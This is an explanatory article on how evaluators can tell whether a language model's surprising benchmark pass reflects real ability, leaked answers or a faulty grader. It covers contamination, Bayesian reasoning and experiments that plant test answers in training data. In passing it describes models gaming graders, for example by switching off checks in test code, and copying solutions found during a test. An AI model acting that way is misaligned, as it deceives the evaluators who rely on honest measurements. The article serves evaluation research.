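# When an AI model does unexpectedly well: real ability, leaked answers or a faulty grader?

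## What can explain an unexpected success

AI developers and outside evaluators learn what a model can do mainly by testing it. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text and code to predict what comes next, and that now write software and carry out long tasks with tools. Sometimes a model passes a test that its evaluators thought was too hard for it. They then have to work out whether the model has the ability they set out to measure, because it can pass without it.

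Suppose evaluators give a model the source code of a railway's timetabling program. Whenever a line closes, the program takes an hour to work out a new timetable for the whole network, and the model has to rewrite it to take at most ten seconds. This would take a specialist about two weeks. Earlier models failed at easier versions, and the evaluators write down beforehand that they give the new model a 5% chance, but it passes.

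### How such a test works

A task like this is usually one item in a benchmark, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) defines as "a curated selection of questions and answers" that gives an objective measure of performance. Every item needs a way to tell right responses from wrong ones. For questions with a short answer, this is an answer key, a list of correct answers prepared in advance. If the item is to add two numbers, an example from *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024), the model succeeds when its output matches the sum in the key.

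Many different programs can solve the same task, so evaluators run the program and check what it does. For the railway task, they might simulate forty different line closures and check each time that the program finishes within ten seconds and never sends two trains onto the same stretch of track. They keep these tests hidden, since a model that could read them might write a program that handles only those forty closures. ProgramBench, a benchmark that Meta released in May 2026, also grades by behaviour. The model may run a finished program but not read its code, and has to write a new one that behaves identically. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* explains that a task counts as solved only when the new program passes every test. When neither an answer key nor a test suite will work, a human marker or a second AI model grades the response.

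A test needs items that are new to the model as well as a sound grader. Machine learning traditionally ensured this by splitting a dataset in two, as the computer scientist Moritz Hardt explains in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Developers could use the training set however they liked, and models were ranked only on the test set. Language models upset this arrangement because their developers train them on large parts of the public internet, where popular benchmarks are also available, and outside evaluators can neither know nor control what a given model was trained on.

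The training cutoff, the date after which a developer added nothing more to the training data, gives some protection against leaked answers. An item written after the cutoff cannot be in the data word for word, but its answer can be, as *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) points out. The paper's example is a question that asks a model to predict, from old evidence, which gene causes a disease. If researchers identified the gene before the cutoff, the model only has to recall it. Cutoff dates also come from the developers, and outsiders cannot verify them.

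### Surprise needs an expectation

A surprising result is a success that the evaluators considered unlikely before the test. The railway pass would surprise a team that had written down a 5% chance of success, but not one that had written down 60%. If nobody wrote down a prediction, it is hard to say afterwards whether the result was surprising.

For a whole benchmark, the expectation can come from other tests. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, compare a model's score on the benchmark in question with its score on a similar reference benchmark. A set of other models supplies the conversion between the two, by rank: a model that beats 80% of them on the reference benchmark should beat about 80% of them on the original. If H is the function that makes this conversion and S is the model's score, the surprise is

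δ = S(original) − H(S(reference)).

In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark, which converts to an expected 37% on the original. It actually scores 72% on the original, so δ is 35 percentage points. This measures the size of the gap, but the evaluator still has to find its cause.

### The rival explanations

Angulo and colleagues compare two students who both score 92% on the same exam. One reasoned through every question and the other had seen the answer key, but nobody could tell them apart by their scores. Animal psychologists are familiar with this problem, according to *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019). When an animal solves a puzzle, they look at its previous training and its familiarity with the set-up, and try to rule out ways it could have learned the solution without using the skill being studied.

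The model may simply have the capability, meaning it can solve new problems of the same kind as those on the test. For example, a model that found a faster method for the test program would also find one for a program it had never seen. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried" (their quotation marks), and they take no position on whether a model is an agent. Reliability is central to their definition. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) likewise treats capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar items. It warns against inferring a weakness from one failed item, because the cause may be ambiguous wording or an error in extracting the answer. The same caution applies to inferring a capability from a single pass.

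It is also hard to decide how much "the same kind" covers. Psychologists discuss this problem as construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains as whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man who can tell genuine Yuan dynasty vases from forgeries. His skill is evidence that he can do the same with Ming vases only if the two kinds of vase are similar enough. Likewise, a pass on the railway task might be evidence of ability in timetabling alone or in software engineering generally, and evaluators should say which they mean before they credit the model with it.

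Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close variants in the training data. It can let a model succeed by memorization, which means reproducing a stored answer instead of working it out. In the simplest case, the railway's engineers published their own rewrite on a code-sharing site, the developer's web crawler picked it up, and the model reproduces it almost line by line.

Semantic duplicates are harder to spot. A semantic duplicate is a training text that poses the same problem in other words. For a test item about rescheduling trains, it could be a forum thread, with code, on how to reschedule a factory when a machine breaks down. Trains correspond to jobs and stretches of track to machines, so the same method works even though the two texts share almost no phrases. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*,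 count a training text as a duplicate if learning to solve its problem is enough to solve the test item, so a text about a more general problem also qualifies. In one of their examples, the benchmark item asks for a function to flatten nested lists into a single list, and the matching training text contains a function that does the same job with different names and a different method.

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) extends the idea of contamination to fragments of a solution and to discussions that point towards the answer. At some point contamination blends into ordinary learning, since a competent engineer has also read about factory scheduling. Angulo and colleagues base the limit on the test's purpose. They count earlier access as contamination when it lets the model reach the score by some means other than the claimed capability. On that view, the forum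 thread spoils the railway task as a test of inventing algorithms but hardly affects it as a test of practical programming.

A model may also do unexpectedly well because it has practised the type of task. The developer might have trained it on thousands of exercises in speeding up slow programs, none of them about railways or anything equivalent. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) regard such training as acceptable, or at least unavoidable; their examples include putting question-and-answer templates into the training data. The gain may be a real capability, but practice distorts comparisons between models, and so the expectation that made the result look surprising. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt asks whether one would prefer a worse student who prepared well for the exam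 or a better student who prepared less.

In test-time leakage, the model gets the answer during the test. The evaluators' copy of the railway code might still contain its version history, the record of every change to the code, including the engineers' own rewrite. The model could open that record and copy the rewrite. It could also find a solution through a web search. Hamin and Edelman call this solution contamination in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Careful control of the training data doesn't prevent it. Even an item that the evaluators wrote yesterday and showed to nobody can leak if its solution is in a folder the model can read. Angulo and colleagues therefore treat this leakage as a property of a single test run, and one that benchmark designers cannot rule out in advance.

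The program may also be bad and the grader may have passed it by mistake. A grader error is a wrong verdict, in either direction, from an answer key, test suite, judge model or human marker. The forty railway tests check for collisions and slow running. If none of them checks that the trains still run, a program that cancels every train passes all forty. Hamin and Edelman call it grader gaming when a model exploits such a gap, for instance by switching off checks in the test code. The fuller write-up from NIST, the standards agency that publishes the Center's work, sets aside whether the model understood that it was breaking the spirit of the task. For the measurement, it matters only that the evaluators intended something else.

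Leakage and grader gaming can occur in the same run. To separate them, Angulo and colleagues ask whether the model's action gave it information about the answer or changed how the grader handled an answer that was already settled. A grader that wrongly fails correct work can also make a later success unexpected. If a faulty test rejected every correct solution for a year, evaluators would come to expect failure, and they would be surprised when a model passed soon after someone repaired it.

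The published pass may also be the best of many attempts. Suppose the team ran the model twenty times and reported only the run that succeeded. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of passing, the chance of at least one pass in twenty is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Kearns lists selective reporting among the things that distort comparisons between models. The program may well work, and a user who can make twenty attempts and recognize the good one will benefit from it, but readers of the report will overestimate how often the model succeeds.

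Several of these explanations can contribute to one pass. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes benchmark scores in general as a mixture of memorized text, generalization from training examples and reliance on surface patterns. On the railway task, the model might recall from the factory thread that the problem is one of machine scheduling, work out for itself how to build that into the existing code, and pass two of the closures only because the tests were lenient. Whether it "really" solved the task would then have no single right answer, so evaluators would do better to ask how much of the task it would have passed without the thread.

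### Three questions about exposure

People who argue over a suspicious pass tend to conflate three questions: whether the test item or something equivalent appeared in the training data, whether that exposure caused the pass, and whether the model would pass a new item of the same kind.

Anyone with access to the training data can search it for the benchmark item. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes such a search, which compares every training task with a set of benchmark items by shared wording, near-duplicate text and meaning.

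Finding a test item in the training data does not show that it helped the model. The engineers' rewrite may have appeared once among trillions of words and left nothing usable in the model. Vetto makes a similar point about ProgramBench, whose tasks come from public code. A model that saw a program's source in training may still be unable to rebuild the program from its behaviour. In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) measured this distinction by putting one part of a test set, answers included, into a model's training data and keeping the other part out. They defined memorization as how much better the model does on the seen part when filling in a missing answer, and exploitation as how much better it does on that part when performing the actual task after further training. Exploitation is the relevant measure of whether seeing the answers helped, but the model might have solved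 a particular seen item without that help.

Most users care about success on new items, and Dekoninck and colleagues base their definition of contamination on it. They call a model contaminated if its score is inflated and does not generalize, whatever its training data held. In the worst case, the model fails on reworded items. In a milder case, it handles reworded items but not new items from the same source, and in the mildest it handles both but not other benchmarks for the same task. Outsiders can apply this definition without seeing any training data, but it also covers narrow practice, where no test item leaked. An evaluator told that a model is contaminated may then look for a leak that never happened. Defining contamination by what is in the training data keeps the three questions separate.

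| Explanation | Was the item in the training data? | Did that exposure cause the pass? | What to expect on a new item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | No, or yes without effect | No | A pass |
| Exact copy, memorized | Yes | Yes | No reason to expect a pass |
| Semantic duplicate | Yes, in other words | Yes | Depends on how much of the method carries over |
| Practice on the type of task | No | No, the practice did | A pass on similar items, less surely on others |
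| Test-time leakage | Irrelevant | No, the answer arrived during the test | No reason to expect a pass |
| Grader error | Irrelevant | No | A false pass if the fault recurs |
| Selective reporting | Irrelevant | No | A pass at the ordinary, lower rate |

Real cases will not always fit one row. If the model learned machine scheduling from the factory thread and can now apply it to trams and airport gates, the answer to all three questions is yes. The data contained the problem, the model passed because of that exposure, and it does have the capability.

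### Two ways to be wrong

An evaluator who credits a model with an ability it lacks may put a program that cancels trains in charge of a railway. Kearns mentions medical harm from AI systems put into use too early because of mistaken estimates. The opposite error is to dismiss a real ability as the result of leaked answers. If that ability is breaking into computer systems, defenders lose time they could have used to prepare.

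## How far one result should move an evaluator

After the railway pass, the evaluators have to divide their belief between an able model, a leaked answer and a faulty grader. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, is the standard way to do this. Its simplest form uses odds. A 5% chance of success is odds of 1 to 19, or one success for every nineteen failures. To compare two explanations of the same evidence,

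posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the odds before anyone considers the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. If the evidence is equally probable under both, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change.

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) applies the rule to graders. The likelihood ratio of a pass is the rate at which the grader accepts right answers divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If the railway tests accept 90% of working programs and 1% of broken ones, the ratio is 90. A pass then turns prior odds of 1 to 19 that the program works into odds of 90 to 19, or a probability of about 83%. But a program that the model copied from the engineers' rewrite works too. To learn about the model's ability, the evaluators have to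 compare that explanation with every other way of passing.

For several explanations, they multiply each one's prior by the probability of a pass if that explanation is true. The result is a weight, and the posterior of each explanation is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights:

P(Eᵢ | pass) = P(Eᵢ) × P(pass | Eᵢ) / Σⱼ P(Eⱼ) × P(pass | Eⱼ).

### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative. The evaluators think there is a 2% chance that the model has the ability, and that an able model would pass 80% of the time. They think there is a 5% chance that a usable answer leaked to the model in training or during the test, and that a model with such an answer would pass 90% of the time. They also allow a 1% chance that the model has neither the ability nor a leaked answer and the grader accepts its wrong program.

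| Explanation | Weight | After the pass | If the model also passes a fresh variant | If it fails the variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016 | 22.5% | 82.7% | 8.4% |
| Leaked answer | 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 | 63.4% | 16.6% | 74.4% |
| Grader accepts a wrong program | 0.01 | 14.1% | 0.7% | 17.2% |

The weights add up to 0.071, so these evaluators gave a pass about a 7% chance. The pass raises the probability of ability from 2% to about 22%, but a leak is still almost three times as likely. The pass barely helps distinguish the two, because its likelihood ratio for ability against a leak is 0.8/0.9, or slightly less than 1. The pass mainly rules out the possibility, initially put at 92%, that the model had no way of passing.

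A better second test is one that an able model would pass and a model with a leaked answer would fail. Suppose the evaluators write a new task about a tram network, with different rules and new tests. They expect an able model to pass it 70% of the time, a model that relied on the leak 5%, and a model that benefited from a grader error 1%. The likelihood ratio for ability against a leak is now 14. If the model passes, the probability of ability rises to about 83%. If it fails, the probability falls to about 8%. It stays above zero because an able model would fail this variant 30% of the time.

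Those figures depend on how well the evaluators built the variant. If they reuse the old tests and the fault is still there, a wrong program passes again, and the probability of real ability reaches only 48%. If the leak was a forum thread whose method also works for trams half the time, that probability reaches only 33%.

Now suppose a second team agrees with the first about leaks and graders but gives the model a 30% chance of having the ability, perhaps because the team has seen it do similar work. The first pass alone raises this team's estimate to about 81%. The two teams' estimates are now nearly sixty points apart, even though both teams saw the same result and neither made a mistake in reasoning.

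### Harder tasks and bigger surprises

Other things being equal, the more surprising a pass is, the more it favours a leak. Making a task harder lowers the prior on ability but hardly affects a model's chance of passing with a leaked answer, because copying the solution to a two-week task takes little more effort than copying the solution to a two-hour one. If the railway task were so hard that the evaluators put the prior on ability at 0.2% instead of 2%, the same pass would leave the probability of ability at about 3% and of a leak at about 80%.

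A very surprising pass can still be strong evidence of ability if the evaluators made leaks and grader errors unlikely before the test. If they wrote the task yesterday and ran the model on a sealed machine, they might put the probability of a leak at 0.1%. With the original 2% prior for ability, one pass then raises the probability of ability to 59%, and grader error is the most likely alternative at 37%. If they also make grader error ten times less likely, the probability of ability after a pass is 89%. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) makes a related point about whole benchmarks: as a benchmark ages, much of its useful signal comes from the few items that are still difficult and uncontaminated.

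Difficulty also makes the grader matter more. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, give a formula for the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If a is the share of the model's answers that are right, e is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and the grader accepts every right answer, then

share of passes that are false = (1 − a)e / [a + (1 − a)e].

If a grader accepts 1% of wrong answers, about 1% of passes are false on a task the model gets right half the time, but about half are false on a task it gets right 1% of the time. Rao and colleagues also checked this on mathematics problems, grouped by how many attempts the model needed before the grader had accepted one answer and rejected another. Human experts who reviewed the accepted answers found 28% wrong for problems that needed two attempts, 35% for three or four, and 49% for five to eight. An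 AI judge found only 12.6% wrong in the hardest group, so a second model may be a poor substitute for a human check.

*UniCode* (2025) similarly models a benchmark score as a mixture of sound and faulty items. Suppose a model solves 2% of the sound items, and 5% of all items are faulty, of which it passes 90%. Its score would be 6.4%, more than three times its true rate, and about 70% of its passes would come from the faulty items. The same faults would barely change the score of a model that solves 90% of the sound items.

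The improbability of a success does not by itself make cheating the likely explanation. In November 2023 the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik insinuated that the American player Hikaru Nakamura might have cheated in online blitz games, because a score of 45.5 points out of 46 was so improbable. Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov (2024), in *Kramnik vs Nakamura*, identify this as the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of the evidence if the player is innocent with the probability that he is innocent given the evidence. An honest streak like Nakamura's may be rare, but cheating by a player like him may be rare too, so the two probabilities have to be compared. According to *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026), the 2024 analysis put the probability that he did not cheat at about 99.6%, and the chess site cleared him after compiling almost 2,000 reports on his play.

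People can commit the same fallacy in a model's favour. If a wrong program has a 1% chance of passing the tests, a program that passes is not necessarily 99% likely to be right.

### When someone finds the leak

Suppose that after the model passes, an engineer finds the railway's own rewrite in the training data. A model can have both the ability to do the task and access to the answer, but the table above treats the explanations as mutually exclusive, so it would now put the probability of real ability at zero.

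To allow for both, assume that an able model with a leaked answer fails only when both routes fail, which happens 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of the time. Ignoring grader error, the probability of ability given the pass and the leak is

(0.02 × 0.98) / (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.98 × 0.9) ≈ 2.2%.

This is almost exactly where the evaluators started. The team that started at 30% ends at about 32%. Statisticians call this "explaining away". Once we know that one sufficient cause is present, the evidence gives little reason to believe in another. The discovery cancels almost all the support that the pass gave to ability, but it isn't evidence that the model lacks the ability.

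*The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a model had real ability even though it had seen the questions before. Alibaba's mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math, had trained on the practice questions of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, as its technical report confirms. With step-by-step reasoning, it got 95.8% of a sample of those questions right, and 96.2% when the researchers changed the stories and the numbers. An evaluator who dismissed the first score because of the known exposure would have underestimated the model.

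Searching for a leak and finding nothing is evidence of real ability, but its strength depends on how likely the search is to find a leak if there is one. If the search would find a real leak 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a negative result raises the probability of real ability from about 22% to 36%. If it would find a real leak only 10% of the time, the probability rises to just 24%. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, warn that a detector may return "no evidence" because the benchmark is clean or because the audit is weak. They want auditors to estimate their chance of detecting a leak before they run the check, because without that estimate nobody can tell how much a negative result should change their view.

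### Many passes, many attempts

Ten passes are much stronger evidence of ability than one only if leaks on the tasks are independent. If each task then has a 5% chance of having leaked, the chance that all ten leaked is 0.05¹⁰, about one in ten trillion. But if the ten tasks came from the same repository and a web crawler copied the whole repository, one event exposed all of them, and its probability is still about 5%.

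Aksu proves that independent checks multiply the odds that an answer is correct, so a few mediocre checks can make it very reliable. When checks share a cause of error, however, adding more may never push the error below a certain floor. Shihab and colleagues apply the same caution to audits. They count all of a model's repeated outputs on one item as a single observation and group near-duplicate items together.

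Asking an AI judge the same question many times also provides less evidence than it seems to. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves that enough independent checks of one answer can make the error as small as one likes, but adds that repeated agreement by a learned judge does not by itself show that the judge is sound. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) points out that repeated calls on the same answer are not independent, because some wrong answers are more persuasive than others. If the judge accepts a particular wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority of nine calls will accept it about 73% of the time, so voting makes this error more likely.

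Drawing many different answers and reporting the best one raises a separate problem. An evaluator who knows only that at least one of n independent attempts passed should replace each pass probability p with

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

This correction raises small probabilities far more than large ones. Suppose the 1% for grader error in the worked example comes from tests that accept about one wrong program in a hundred, more or less at random. Over twenty attempts, the chance that they accept at least one wrong program rises to about 18%. An able model and a model with a leaked answer were both likely to pass on the first attempt, so more attempts raise their chances only a little. The probability that ability explains the result therefore ends at about 8% instead of 22%. If the fault is fixed, so that the tests accept every program, nineteen more attempts don't make an undeserved pass any more likely,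 and the probability of ability ends at 25%.

It is better to publish the full count of passes. One pass in twenty attempts practically rules out an 80% success rate, but a report of "at least one pass" does not. Sixteen passes in twenty would practically rule out the explanation that the grader accepts one in every hundred wrong programs, but would not rule out leaked answers.

### Is a prior of one half neutral?

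Lan and colleagues turn a statistical test for leaks into something that looks like a probability. They make the model answer at once, without written reasoning, and compare its performance on the original questions with its performance on versions with new numbers. An advantage on the originals suggests that the model has stored the answers. The test yields a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no real advantage. From this they compute an upper limit on the Bayes factor, the likelihood ratio for contamination against no contamination:

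BF = 1 / (−e × p × ln p) for p up to 1/e (about 0.37), and BF = 1 above that.

They then set the prior probability of contamination at 0.5 and report BF/(BF + 1) as the "contamination confidence". They chose 0.5 to avoid "injecting subjective bias", but their appendix gives the formula for any other prior. The following figures apply that formula to three priors.

| p-value | Upper limit on BF | Limit with a prior of 5% | With a prior of 50% | With a prior of 90% |
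|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 5% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 11% | 71% | 96% |
| 0.01 | 8.0 | 30% | 89% | 99% |
| 0.001 | 53 | 74% | 98% | 99.8% |

When OpenAI's GPT-4o had to answer GSM8K test questions immediately, it got 55.65% of the originals right and 52.99% of the altered ones. Lan and colleagues report a contamination confidence of 0.855 for this gap and flag the model as contaminated. An auditor who initially put the probability of contamination at 5% would raise it to at most 24% based on the same data.

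There is a reasonable case for the fixed prior, since it lets readers compare models on one scale and stops an auditor's opinion of a developer from affecting the score. With the prior fixed, the score is another way of writing the Bayes factor, so anyone can convert it back and apply their own prior.

The confidence score is much harder to defend as the probability that a benchmark leaked. According to the appendix, the score is an upper bound, so 0.98 means "at most 98%, if you started at 50%". It also can't fall below 0.5, so a clean result never lowers anyone's suspicion. Lan and colleagues say that 0.5 means no statistical evidence of contamination, but a reader could easily take "confidence 0.5" to mean an even chance of it.

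Whether one half is a neutral prior also depends on the exact question. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) argue in *BeyondBench* that as training data grows to the scale of the web, it becomes nearly certain to contain at least one item from a public benchmark. Suppose each of 500 items has an independent 1% chance of being in the data. The chance that at least one is there is over 99%, the chance for any particular item is 1%, and the chance that all 500 are there is practically zero. One half is not neutral for any of these. It is also far from neutral for the railway task, where a 50% prior on a leak would cut the probability of real ability after the pass from about 22% to about 3%.

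*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* avoids the problem by defining "score confidence" without a prior. This confidence falls as the gap widens between the benchmark score and the score the model would get without contamination. That may be enough for comparing scores, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular pass was genuine.

### A precedent from medical research

Medical researchers had a similar argument twenty years ago. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, asked what share of statistically significant findings are true. Let R be the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those that a field tests, 1 − β the chance that a study detects a true relationship, and α the chance that a false one reaches significance. The share of positive findings that are true is then

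PPV = (1 − β)R / (R − βR + α).

Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, noted that this is simpler in odds form, where you multiply the prior odds R by a likelihood ratio of (1 − β)/α. In Ioannidis's main example, researchers test 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia, and about ten of the links are real. With a 60% chance of detecting a real link and a 5% significance threshold, the likelihood ratio is 12. A significant result raises the probability of a real link twelvefold, but only from 1 in 10,000 to 12 in 10,000.

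Ioannidis also included bias, u, the share of analyses that should have been negative but that researchers report as positive because of flawed design or selective reporting. In AI evaluation, leaks and grader errors have a similar effect, since they turn what should have been failures into passes. Ioannidis (2007) later showed that even without chance errors, the probability that a finding is true cannot exceed 1 − u/(R + u), so bias must be smaller than the prior odds for a finding to be more likely true than false. The railway example has a similar limit. Even if an able model passed every time, the probability that ability explains the pass could not exceed 0.02/(0.02 + 0.045 + 0.01), or about 27%. Getting past that limit would require reducing leaks and grader errors or running a different test.

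The statisticians Goodman and Greenland (2007) object that Ioannidis's argument is partly circular, because the only kinds of study that end up above 50% are those he started at 50% or more. They blame his bias term, which greatly weakens all evidence, and his decision to count only whether a result was significant, not how strong it was. Ioannidis replied that his formulas work with any p-value, that his estimates ranged from 0.1% to 85%, and that bias is real and people should measure it, not ignore it. Both sides have a point that applies to AI tests. An assumed rate of leakage can determine the answer before anyone looks at the evidence, and recording only a pass discards useful detail. If the railway program repeats an odd variable name from the engineers' rewrite, that is far stronger evidence of copying than the pass alone.

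Ioannidis also argued that findings are less credible when many teams study the same question. Goodman and Greenland answered that more studies increase the number of false findings but not their proportion. The disagreement is largely about which results readers see. When every team publishes every result, each study counts as much as it would alone, but readers who hear only that at least one team succeeded need to make the same correction as for the best of twenty attempts. That correction matters when many companies test many models and announce the successes.

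Medicine's remedy was replication. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, show that replicating a finding raises the probability that it is true. They cite a survey of gene associations in which only six of the 166 associations studied at least three times replicated consistently. Retesting a model on a new variant of the task can serve the same purpose for an AI result, as long as the leak or grader fault does not carry over to the variant.

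### Where the priors come from

All of this depends on priors, and one objection is that evaluators make them up. Wren (2005), in *Truth, Probability, and Frameworks*, raised this objection against Ioannidis, arguing that nobody knows beforehand how probable a hypothesis is, so an argument that starts from that probability begs the question. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* (2022), a later account of the debate, also mentions critics who found Ioannidis's assumptions too pessimistic. The worry is serious for AI tests because someone who wants to dismiss a result can choose a high prior for leakage, and a developer can choose a low one.

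Evaluators can sometimes take a prior from counts of similar cases. Exam boards face a similar problem when a student may have seen the questions in advance, and van der Linden and Lewis (2015), in *Bayesian Checks on Cheating on Tests*, propose reporting the posterior odds of cheating instead of p-values. *Item pre-knowledge true prevalence in clinical anatomy* estimates that between 1.2% and 3.7% of students had advance knowledge in six sittings of an anatomy exam. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2016), in *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?*, describe a detection method that catches 80% of such students and wrongly flags 3% of the others. With a prior of 2%, a student flagged by that method has about a 35% chance of having cheated, which is a good reason to investigate but not to expel anyone. For AI, counts of withdrawn claims and the record of past forecasts could supply similar priors.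 They would be rough, since no two tests are quite alike, and even the anatomy estimates have standard deviations nearly as large as the estimates.

When evaluators lack good counts, they can use a range of estimates and check whether the conclusion holds across it. The chess analysis did this, and its result held across plausible rates of cheating. The railway result is more sensitive to the estimates used. In the figures below, the numbers for leaks and grader error stay fixed and only the prior on ability changes.

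| Prior on ability | After the pass | If the model also passes the variant | If it fails the variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7% | 54% | 2% |
| 2% | 22.5% | 83% | 8% |
| 7% | 50% | 94% | 24% |
| 30% | 81% | 99% | 58% |

After the model passes the first test, real ability is the most likely explanation only for evaluators who started out fairly optimistic, and its probability is above 50% only for those whose prior was above about 7%. If the model also passes a fresh variant of the test, a prior above about 0.4% is enough to put ability above 50%. Two evaluators who disagree about the first result would therefore do better to write a good variant than to argue about whose prior is right. If the model failed the variant, they would be further apart in one respect, because the optimist would still think ability more likely than not, and they would need a third test.

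## Experiments that expose models to test answers on purpose

In the worked example, we assumed that a model with a usable leaked answer would pass 90% of the time. Researchers can measure how much a leak helps by causing one, as Magar and Schwartz did when they put only part of a test set into a model's training data. If researchers choose those items at random, a clearly higher score on them must come from the exposure. Some teams compare exposed and unexposed items within a single model, which avoids training a second one. Others also train a matching model on the same data without any test items.

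The comparison is unreliable if the held-out items resemble the inserted ones. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, found that all the commonly used benchmarks contained near-duplicate questions, or questions that gave away the answer to another. They had to filter these out before starting.

### How many copies it takes

Bordt and colleagues trained small language models from scratch and inserted questions from seven benchmarks into the training data, repeating each question between 4 and 144 times. In the results below, they trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter (an adjustable number in the model). This ratio, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, makes good use of a fixed amount of computation.

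| Parameters | Questions never seen | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies added about 6 percentage points for the smallest model and about 16 for the two largest. A single copy often added only one or two points, roughly the margin of error.

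In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, inserting test items up to 256 times. The larger models memorized items after fewer copies. For models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy was enough to raise accuracy on three of the benchmarks. The same number of copies had less effect on models trained on 500 billion tokens. The number of copies therefore means little unless one also knows how much other text the model trained on.

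In most of these tests the model only has to rank the right option above a few wrong ones. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, 2026) instead used MATH, a set of competition problems that require a written solution. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on data containing up to 3,162 copies of the whole test set. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as models trained without the test set. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped.

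The low doses had still left a mark. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured the loss, which is how badly a model predicts the text of the reference solutions, and fitted the curve

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) × C^(−α(R)),

where C is the computing power used in training and R the number of copies. E is the floor that the loss approaches as computing power grows without limit. For clean training data the floor was about 3.59. Almost all the models that had seen even one copy of the test set were already below it. If the curve holds at any scale, no amount of clean training could have given them so low a loss, and yet they solved hardly any more problems than the clean models. An auditor could correctly conclude that such a model had seen the test and be wrong to discount its score.

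Long answers are also harder to recite. If a model had a 99% chance of reproducing each token correctly, it would complete a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 1,000-token solution 0.004% of the time. In real models, the chance of reproducing the next token rises as the recitation continues, so the decline with length is less steep, and it nearly disappears after training on enough copies. But randomness easily disrupts recitation. When Schaeffer and colleagues raised the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token, from 0 to 1, the scores of heavily contaminated models fell by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for lightly contaminated ones. The railway engineers' rewrite would be thousands of tokens long, so a model is unlikely to recite it after a single exposure. The idea behind it might fit in one sentence, though, and these experiments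 reveal little about how easily a model retains an idea.

### Forgetting

Models can forget test questions they have memorized. Bordt and colleagues inserted the questions early in the training of their smallest model and then continued with fresh text. After another 2.5 billion tokens, the Chinchilla-optimal amount of training data for this model, exposure still raised accuracy at every number of repetitions tested. After five times that amount, even questions the model had seen 144 times gave no advantage. Some of the advantage remained when they instead cycled through the same 100 million tokens, so complete forgetting required new text.

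Much the same happened in OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Four copies of each question raised its accuracy by 17 points on average, and 87% of that gain disappeared after 13% of the remaining training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and also found substantial forgetting, but the effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant after five portions of fresh text. The smallest number of copies also kept a significant effect, while the intermediate numbers did not. This is most likely because the groups of questions differed in difficulty from the start, so a leftover advantage of a point or two in such experiments deserves little weight.

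The timing of exposure also matters. When Wei and colleagues inserted items only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized them. When they inserted them only in the last quarter, it memorized more than when they spread the same items over the whole run. Bordt and colleagues instead found the strongest effect for evenly spread copies, but both teams agree that early exposure matters least. This makes a stray web page in a huge collection of text less worrying than a leak in fine-tuning, the shorter training on selected examples that developers do last.

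### Training texts that pose the same problem

These experiments inserted exact copies, but Spiesberger and colleagues studied semantic duplicates, which they call "soft" contamination. They first looked for naturally occurring duplicates in the public training data of Olmo 3, a newer model in the same family. They searched a 1% sample of the main training text and all the fine-tuning data, about 260 gigabytes in total.

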